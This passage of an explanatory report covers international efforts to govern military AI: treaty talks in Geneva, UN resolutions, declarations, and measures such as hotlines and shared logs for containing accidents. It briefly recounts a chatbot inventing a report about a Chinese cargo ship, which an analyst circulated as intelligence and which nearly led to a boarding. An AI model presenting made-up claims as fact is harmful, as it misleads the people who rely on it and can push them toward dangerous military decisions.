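Anthropic's two limits were also narrow. They did not restrict target identification, and the company listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses it was proud of. Even if the Pentagon had fully accepted both limits, they would not have applied to the target list that included the Minab school or to a chatbot's report about a ship.

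The two exceptions seem to call for different treatment. Tests can largely show whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. A government could reasonably hear the supplier's warning, run its own tests under Directive 3000.09 and then overrule the supplier, with a named official answering for the result. The US government did not need to label the supplier a security risk to do that, since Amodei had already conceded that the department could choose other contractors. The label may also discourage other companies from disclosing their own models' faults, because they have seen a competitor lose its government business over a safety objection.

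No test can show how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Congress has to decide that, and it has not yet done so. The Senate committee's draft is fairly detailed on autonomous weapons but less specific about domestic surveillance than several bills that other senators proposed.

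## International negotiations on human control of military AI

A treaty could bind many armies, whereas Anthropic's contract terms could have limited only how one country's forces used its model. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to keep drafting for two more years, without deciding whether the result would be binding. For now, the same law of armed conflict applies to armies whether or not they use AI.

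### What the law of armed conflict already requires

Most of the relevant rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977.

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim at fighters and military objects, but not at civilians or civilian buildings.
- *Proportionality.* They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a missile launcher may be lawful even if two passers-by are likely to die. Destroying a full bus to hit one army lorry almost certainly is not.
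- *Precautions.* Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.
- *Weapons review.* A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The core of the first three rules still binds them as customary law, which is practice that states accept as legally binding. Relatively few governments are known to review new weapons systematically, and those that do seldom publish the results.

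None of these rules mentions human control. Lawyers who think the law implies it start from the phrase "those who plan or decide upon", which can only mean people. Suppose a commander releases a drone in the morning to search for launchers, and in the afternoon it finds one beside a bread queue. Somebody has to judge whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths. The commander cannot have made that judgement without knowing about the queue, and software that recognises launchers has not made it either.

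Other lawyers reply that people must use weapons lawfully but need not approve every shot. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell, and a court would judge the gunner on the information available at the time of firing. A commander who knows that an area is empty desert could let the drone operate there for hours without breaking any rule. If software distinguished tanks from buses better than tired soldiers did, the duty to take precautions might even be a reason to use it.

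Both sides accept that the commander must know enough about where, when and against what the weapon will act. They disagree about how much is enough, and the treaty gives no figure. Most of the argument concerns cases between a ten-minute search of one square kilometre, which is fairly easy to defend, and a day-long search of a whole city, which is very hard to defend.

The duty to take precautions also applies to targets that software suggests. If the reports about the school in Minab are right, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, and they would have trouble arguing that they had done everything feasible. But boarding a ship is not legally an "attack", so these rules would hardly have applied to the case of the false report about the Chinese cargo.

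These four rules also do little to keep a war from escalating, because states wrote them to protect people once fighting has begun. A strike on an enemy's warning radar could satisfy all four and still convince the enemy that a nuclear attack was coming. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force governs whether a state may fight, but it does not set out how a government should check a warning before acting on it.

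### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. States can add protocols on particular weapons to the convention. In 1995 they added one banning blinding lasers before any army had deployed them in large numbers, which is an encouraging precedent for the current talks. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

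The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block even a very popular proposal. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, governments do not decide independently, and small countries rarely block an agreement alone, though large ones can do so more easily. The advantage of consensus is that any protocol adopted would have the agreement of the countries that build most of the weapons.

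The experts have worked from a draft by their Dutch chair. It describes an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that fits several positions. "Context-appropriate" allows less supervision over open sea than over a city. "Judgement" is the term in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and a commander can exercise it entirely before launch. "Control", which most treaty supporters prefer, suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does.

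The phrase alone would settle little, but the draft also listed practical measures, such as limits on the types of target and on where and for how long the weapon could operate, and a way for operators to deactivate it. Such limits made mistakes 1,200 times rarer in the earlier example of a munition searching for missile launchers. An inspector or a court could also check compliance with these limits more easily than whether an officer had exercised judgement.

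Many supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation and guardian of the law of armed conflict, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. A milder version of the two-tier treaty would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which are already illegal.

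The difference is large in practice. In 2024, according to their maker, ten drones flew to the Ukrainian front to attack whatever they found. Their use would probably break the ICRC's rules, since they reportedly hit soldiers as well as a truck. Under the milder version, the maker could argue that a commander might lawfully use them where no civilians remained. A ship's automatic missile defence should comply with both.

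Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol this autumn. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) uses a looser criterion, describing the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

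In early September the expert group agreed on a text to send to the conference. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, so the figure means that none objected, but it is little evidence of enthusiasm. Agence France-Presse called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, in a report carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, called it heavily watered down.

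### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties review it about every five years, and many governments had treated the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 as the deadline for starting real negotiations. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports.

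The main argument was over a single sentence that would tell the experts what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
2. By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
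3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

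Løvold writes that Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Much of this happened in private, and Løvold openly takes a side, but JURIST and the Associated Press report the same result. The expert group is to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

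The word "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners fear, because it has led to a treaty before. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, whereas the weapons experts do not know whether their text will become one. They have to reach consensus on the content before the parties reach consensus on its legal form, so a government that dislikes the text has at least two more chances to block it.

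Officials reacted more warmly than campaigners did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as disappointing, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement and leaves office at the end of the year without one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who had helped to propose the negotiations, said that diplomats are "very slow".

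The outcome is better than no mandate because the experts now have a deadline and a document to write. Neither Russia nor the United States seems likely to accept in 2028 what it refused in 2026, unless there is an accident or a change of government.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no country has a veto, but its resolutions on these matters do not bind states. Support there for action on autonomous weapons has been high and steady. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first such resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. It approved the next two by 161 to 3 and 156 to 5. In October 2026 it approved another with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which does not give the other votes.

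The 2025 text is closest to the fears that Sierra Leone and others expressed in the Security Council. It mentions the spread of the weapons to armed groups and "miscalculations, lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It also called on the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. Most states had therefore already made this request when the Review Conference failed to meet it.

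In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, but Human Rights Watch (2024) lists 15 abstentions, including China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. It notes that several of these governments are investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The last six countries also border Russia or are close to it, and may well have feared a rule that they would follow and Russia would not.

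A separate series of resolutions covers military AI as a whole, including its use in intelligence and planning. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first, resolution 79/239, in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI from design to disposal, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views. He published them in mid-2025 and recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

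According to Klare, the committee voted by 166 to 5 in November 2025 to let the Secretary-General hold a three-day exchange of views in 2026 and have UN staff summarise it. That exchange appears to have been the Geneva talks in June at which Bode criticised nominal control. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before, but now said that this one risked "creating a global governance regime". A three-day exchange of views is far from a global regime, but the American delegates may have been concerned about what it could lead to, since the weapons talks also began informally.

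### Summits and declarations

Governments have also made voluntary promises outside the UN, but the United States and China have stopped endorsing them as the texts have become more specific. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including both countries, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them.

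At the summit in The Hague, the United States launched its own Political Declaration, the guidelines for which Blinken took credit in the Security Council. Its signatories promise that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses, that staff will learn about the systems' limits and the danger of automation bias, and that people will be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. France followed in February 2025 with the Paris Declaration, in which about two dozen governments pledged not to leave life-and-death decisions to a weapon operating completely outside human control. The word "completely" limits the pledge to weapons that few armies want, so it constrains them little.

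| Text | Covers AI advice and intelligence? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, when they lead to an attack | Yes |
| Weapons convention text, due in 2028 | Probably not | Undecided |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No |
| Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No |
| The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña summit texts | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No |
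| Paris Declaration (2025) | No | No |

A voluntary promise can still have some effect if a government turns it into orders for its own forces, as the Pentagon did with its directive. But the promise gives other governments no legal grounds to complain when those orders change.

### The Security Council since September 2025

The Security Council can bind all UN members, but it has not used that power to set rules for military AI. It issued a statement on 31 December 2025, but Council statements do not create legal obligations.

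On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended, the Council held another high-level debate, on conflict resolution in "an era of rapid technological change". According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and that they had a special duty to keep competition over new technology from destabilising international peace. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC (2026), argued that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. Her wording is broader than most of the Geneva texts because a "method" could include how an army uses software to choose targets.

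The most practical development may be the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November. Such groups can hear evidence and keep a subject under discussion between debates, but they cannot adopt decisions. The group's usefulness depends largely on whether members bring it actual incidents. A briefing on how a chatbot's mistake nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship would be considerably more awkward for two of the Council's permanent members than another round of prepared speeches, but it would also be more useful to the Council.

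### How far Sierra Leone's requests have been met

Kabba's demand for human agency in all military uses of AI has a great deal of political support, but no new binding rule requires it. The proposed ban on using generative AI against civilians has made no visible progress as a separate measure. Accountability for "foreseeable" risks is still left to national law, which in the United States mostly means rules that the Pentagon can change or waive.

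On fairer governance, the UN created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue in August 2025, a month before Kabba spoke. These give poorer countries a place in the discussions and a source of expert advice. But governments restricted both to non-military AI. Otherwise, the panel would have been an obvious body to carry out the worldwide survey Kabba requested of military uses and their risks.

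That survey is the request governments could meet most easily, but there is still no sign of one. The Secretary-General's 2025 report gathered governments' views on military AI, not records of what happened when they used it. A modest start would be a standard form for reporting errors and near misses, with locations and technical details removed. States might refuse to fill it in, but the Senate committee's proposal for a repository of failures suggests that at least some American politicians want their government to collect the same information.

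Kabba had asked for less from the Council itself. The Council has promoted the subject by debating it but has done much less to ensure compliance with international law, and Sierra Leone no longer has a Council seat to use to press the point.

### Why most texts stop at weapons

The texts closest to becoming binding cover machines that select and attack targets without a person. Neither the analyst's chatbot nor Maven fits that description, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons that every country signed and obeyed would not have affected the cases of the Chinese ship or the school in Minab.

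The focus on autonomous weapons is understandable. Campaigners can explain a killer robot in one sentence, and diplomats can at least try to define one. It is much harder to say where a targeting tool ends and ordinary office software begins. For example, the chatbot that misidentified the cargo could also have summarised a catering contract. Armies also keep their intelligence methods more secret than their weapons, which they display at parades and arms fairs.

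States could avoid the problem of definition with a rule that applies to the decision instead of the software. For example, they could agree that nobody may order an attack or a boarding based on an AI-generated claim until a person has checked the claim against a source the AI did not use. This rule would have covered the ship, and it might have covered the school if "AI-generated" included a list Maven had assembled from old records. Like other checks that take time, this check would need an exception for incoming missiles.

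Of the existing texts, the Political Declaration comes closest to addressing these risks, because it covers decision support and names automation bias. The United States wrote it, yet three years later an American analyst circulated information that a chatbot had made up as intelligence. This failure suggests that a promise to train staff needs to be backed by more specific measures. It does not prove the guidelines useless, since nobody knows how many errors they have prevented.

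### Arguments for and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty say existing law is too vague. They argue that a specific limit on area, duration or type of target would give legal advisers a firmer rule to cite than the current standard of "everything feasible" when a commander is in a hurry, and would give manufacturers a common design standard. A treaty could also require exporters to keep the weapons away from armed groups, a particular concern in West Africa.

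Supporters of a treaty also argue that it can influence countries that stay out. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which its supporters negotiated outside the weapons convention after consensus talks there had produced only weak limits. The trade in those mines fell sharply, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, so a ban may hold only until its members feel in danger.

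The main argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons is that careful states would accept limits and then face reckless states that had not. Supporters can answer that limits on area and duration still work when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, and that the two-tier proposals allow automatic defence against missiles. A ban on all autonomous weapons that attack people is harder to reconcile with Ukraine's position, since much of the attacking force Ukraine is trying to stop consists of soldiers.

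A badly written treaty could also make matters worse. If it required only that a person approve each attack, a government could call even 20-second approvals lawful human control. Opponents add that software changes faster than treaties, but this is less of a problem for limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, which don't depend on how the software works. Their more serious objection is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone is in a mode that needs approval, and no draft treaty has solved this problem.

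The United States and Russia object that existing law is enough, but their argument would be more persuasive if they said more about how they apply that law. A government could show that current law works by explaining, after a mistaken strike, which precautions its forces took and why they failed, but the Pentagon has not yet done this for the Minab strike.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for doing so quickly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, but its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. China joined in 2020, but the United States and Russia are still not parties to it.

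## Measures between states to contain an accident

Even if every army adopted good safeguards, automated weapons would sometimes hit the wrong ship or aircraft. The government whose ship or aircraft was hit would then have to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and agreed procedures, lower the chance of a misreading. Lawfare, an American legal site, notes that governments have returned to these measures because treaties and bans have become harder to create or maintain.

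### Accident or attack?

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile without a warhead flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed, hurting nobody. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. That August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, so its first explanation was incomplete at best. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, though restraint might have been harder if the missile had hit a barracks during a crisis.

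An apology is weak evidence that a strike was an accident, because a government that attacked deliberately has almost as much reason to apologise as one that did not. To use invented numbers, suppose the victim thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a strike was deliberate, and that the attacker would call it an accident after 95 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. The attacker's claim should then lower the victim's estimate only to about 46 per cent.

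- Chance that the strike was deliberate, given the apology: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46 per cent

The apology has hardly changed the victim's estimate. Suppose the attacker instead hands over records that match the victim's own radar data. It would do this after 70 per cent of accidents, but could do it after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks.

- Chance that the strike was deliberate, given the records: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 7 per cent

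The most useful measures therefore produce evidence that a guilty government would find hard to fake.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the problem is not new, because leaders have never fully controlled their own troops. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Europe signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. But a drone that has lost contact with its operators can keep attacking after its government has apologised, which would make the apology look like a lie.

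### Hotlines, naval rules and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The two countries agreed on a hotline the following June. Films usually show a red telephone, but it was a teleprinter, which worked like this:

1. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so that they would discover a fault before a crisis.
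2. In an emergency, a leader's staff sent a written message in their own language.
3. Staff at the other end translated it and took it to their leader.
4. The leader could consult advisers before replying, which is difficult during a phone call.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The message was fairly easy to believe, since the Soviet navy was nearby and could track the aircraft.

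The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked at a much lower level. Soviet and American ships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance between them. Instead, it gave captains and navies a procedure:

1. Ships manoeuvring near each other signal what they are about to do and keep clear of each other's formations.
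2. Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
3. Each navy normally gives three to five days' warning of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.
4. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, the officers posted at embassies.
5. Naval officers from both sides meet every year to go through the cases.

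By one commonly cited American count, incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may not explain the whole decline, because other things changed too, including relations between the two governments. Its ban on aiming weapons probably helped captains judge intent, because once both navies had stopped doing it casually, a gun aimed at a ship was a real warning. But the agreement could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to protest at their route.

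Missile launch notices deal with a similar danger, that a radar crew will mistake a test for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Staff at dedicated centres in both capitals pass on the messages. (The New START treaty, which limited both countries' warheads and required further notifications, expired in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement is separate.)

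Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

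### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss the incident. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese government refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

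Chinese officials may have stayed silent in 2001 because they did not know what they were allowed to say, while the refusal in 2023 was a protest. Better equipment would not have fixed either problem, though giving duty officers permission in advance to exchange basic facts might have helped in 2001. Horowitz and Scharre accept that military talks are hardest when the two sides most need them.

Rules that soldiers can follow without a phone call may hold up better than hotlines, which can go unanswered. India and China had agreements from 1996 and 2005 restricting military behaviour along their disputed border. These did not prevent deadly fighting there in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think they probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided firearms and fought with clubs and stones instead.

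### Proposals for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how military drones behave around other countries' forces, especially at sea and in the air. They presented it as an idea to examine. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to explore whether such an agreement could work. One participant at the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) discussed measures for uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific and noted that most armed forces have relatively little experience operating them.

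*Agreed behaviour* is the closest equivalent to the 1972 rules. An unmanned boat could keep 500 metres from any foreign warship, answer a standard radio query, and stop if it hits something. Engineers can program such rules more easily than "use good seamanship". But an opponent who knows the rules can exploit them, for example by surrounding a boat with small craft so that it has nowhere to go.

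*Markings* could show that a craft has no crew and how much it does by itself. Without a marking, a captain who gets no answer by radio can't tell whether the boat is empty or its crew is ignoring the call. But a marking would also show an opponent which craft it could seize or shoot at without killing anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese navy vessel picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines and kept it for five days. It would surely have hesitated to seize a crewed submarine. States that use markings would also need an understanding that an unmanned craft still belongs to its government.

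*Closed areas* would keep autonomous systems away from places where a mistake would be especially dangerous, such as the waters around a disputed island or the approaches to a nuclear warning radar. This is the only one of these measures that does much to prevent inadvertent escalation, because operators would learn where the other side's red lines are. Governments might not want to reveal what they most fear losing, but they could hide it by closing a larger area or adding a few unimportant ones.

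*Prompt notification* would require a government to report a craft that is out of control before knowing why. But if a navy has 200 unmanned boats and each loses contact once a month, reporting every case would mean more than six messages a day, and the other side would soon stop reading them. Reporting only boats that lose contact within 20 kilometres of a foreign ship would be more useful.

*Sharing logs* after an accident would provide the kind of evidence that lowered the victim's estimate from 50 to 7 per cent in the earlier example. Navies will worry about revealing how their sensors work, but they could release only the boat's position, speed, orders received and software version for the last hour.

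### The talks between the United States and China

Horowitz argues that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks, which China had suspended the year before, and to start a dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not issue a joint statement. The promise the two presidents made in November 2024 covered only nuclear weapons.

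Their governments have since discussed two channels that might carry news of an accident. The first is for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report, *Bessent* (2026). Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, in almost identical words quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

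The second channel is military. During the same visit, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The one-page Chinese announcement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither account mentions AI. On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that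 disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the memorandum. It is unclear whether the two sides have signed it since.

An accident with an unmanned boat might not clearly belong to either channel. Bessent described the first as a way to send warnings about serious incidents involving a country's AI models, which seems to fit a runaway cyberattack better than a collision. Officers handling the second might not know what the boat's software had done. States should decide now which office would handle such an accident.

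Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the agreement covered "major military actions". The difference is large because accidents tend to begin with minor actions. For example, a patrol boat might change course and collide with a frigate. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

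Bessent had earlier said he expected the AI dialogue to cover testing of advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scholars from different countries also hold unofficial talks on military AI. These talks don't commit governments to anything, so participants can discuss embarrassing scenarios that officials would avoid. Southeast Asian states have a regional forum for such measures, but it works by consensus and rarely settles contested issues.

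### What an outsider can check

If two navies promised that their armed boats would fire only after a person approved, the promise would be hard to verify. An inspector could confirm that the software requires approval, but a technician could upload a different version the next day in a few minutes, without changing the outside of the boat. Even with the original software, an inspector watching from a ship could not tell whether the person ashore had studied the picture or pressed the button out of habit.

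Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The missiles looked the same from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what goes on inside a model, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that work on verification was under way in both software and hardware, according to the United Nations transcript.

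For now, states could check things that are visible or that leave a trace. Satellites and radar can show whether boats stay out of a closed area. A state that detects only one breach in five will probably miss a single breach, but it has about an 89 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Inspectors could also examine a physical switch that keeps the gun disconnected until someone aboard a mother ship closes it, though they would have to check for a hidden second circuit that bypasses the switch.

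States can also make logs harder to forge. A computer can reduce a log file to a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. Each navy could deposit a new hash with a neutral country every hour. The hash reveals nothing useful about the boat's mission. After an accident, the navy would release the log, and the other side would recalculate the hash to check that nobody had edited the file since the hash was deposited. A matching hash would not prove that the log was accurate when it was recorded, so investigators would still compare the log with their own radar tracks.

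### A collision at night

In a hypothetical case, an unmanned patrol boat runs into a foreign frigate in a disputed strait, injuring four sailors. Three more boats of the same type are nearby. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with boats full of explosives, so the frigate's captain has good reason to fear that this one was meant to explode.

1. *First minute.* The boat's markings and radio signal identify its owner and show that it has no crew. The captain knows whom to call and that nobody needs rescuing.
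2. *Next three minutes.* The nearest of the other boats is 3 kilometres away. At 30 knots it could arrive in a little over three minutes, too soon for any phone call. Under the agreed rules, all boats within 10 kilometres stop after a collision. The captain sees them stop on radar and holds fire.
3. *After 20 minutes.* The owner sends a notification. It says that it ordered no attack, does not yet know the cause and has withdrawn the other boats.
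4. *After an hour.* Duty officers at the two naval headquarters speak. They agree that the frigate may keep the wreck for now, and the owner suspends every boat with the same software.
5. *Second day.* The owner releases the log. It matches the deposited hashes and the frigate's radar, and shows that a software update that morning had made the boat treat the frigate's lights as two small vessels with a gap between them.
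6. *Second week.* The radar tracks also show that the boat had spent 15 minutes inside a closed area. The owner admits the breach, which its operators should have noticed.
7. *Sixth week.* The navies meet. The owner pays for the damage and injuries, and both sides agree to test updates away from foreign ships.

The second step matters most, because if the other boats had kept coming, the captain would probably have fired long before anyone could produce a log. It works only if the boats receive the order to stop or detect the collision themselves. Jamming could block the order, so the rule needs a default, such as stopping whenever a boat loses contact near a foreign ship, though a navy would not accept that default in wartime.

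A government could still stage the collision and then follow every step. It would have to falsify the boat's log as events unfolded, and it could not do this often, because nobody would believe a third "accident" in a month. Making the boat's owner pay for the damage, whatever the cause, would further discourage staged collisions. Space law already makes a state liable for damage its satellites cause on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.
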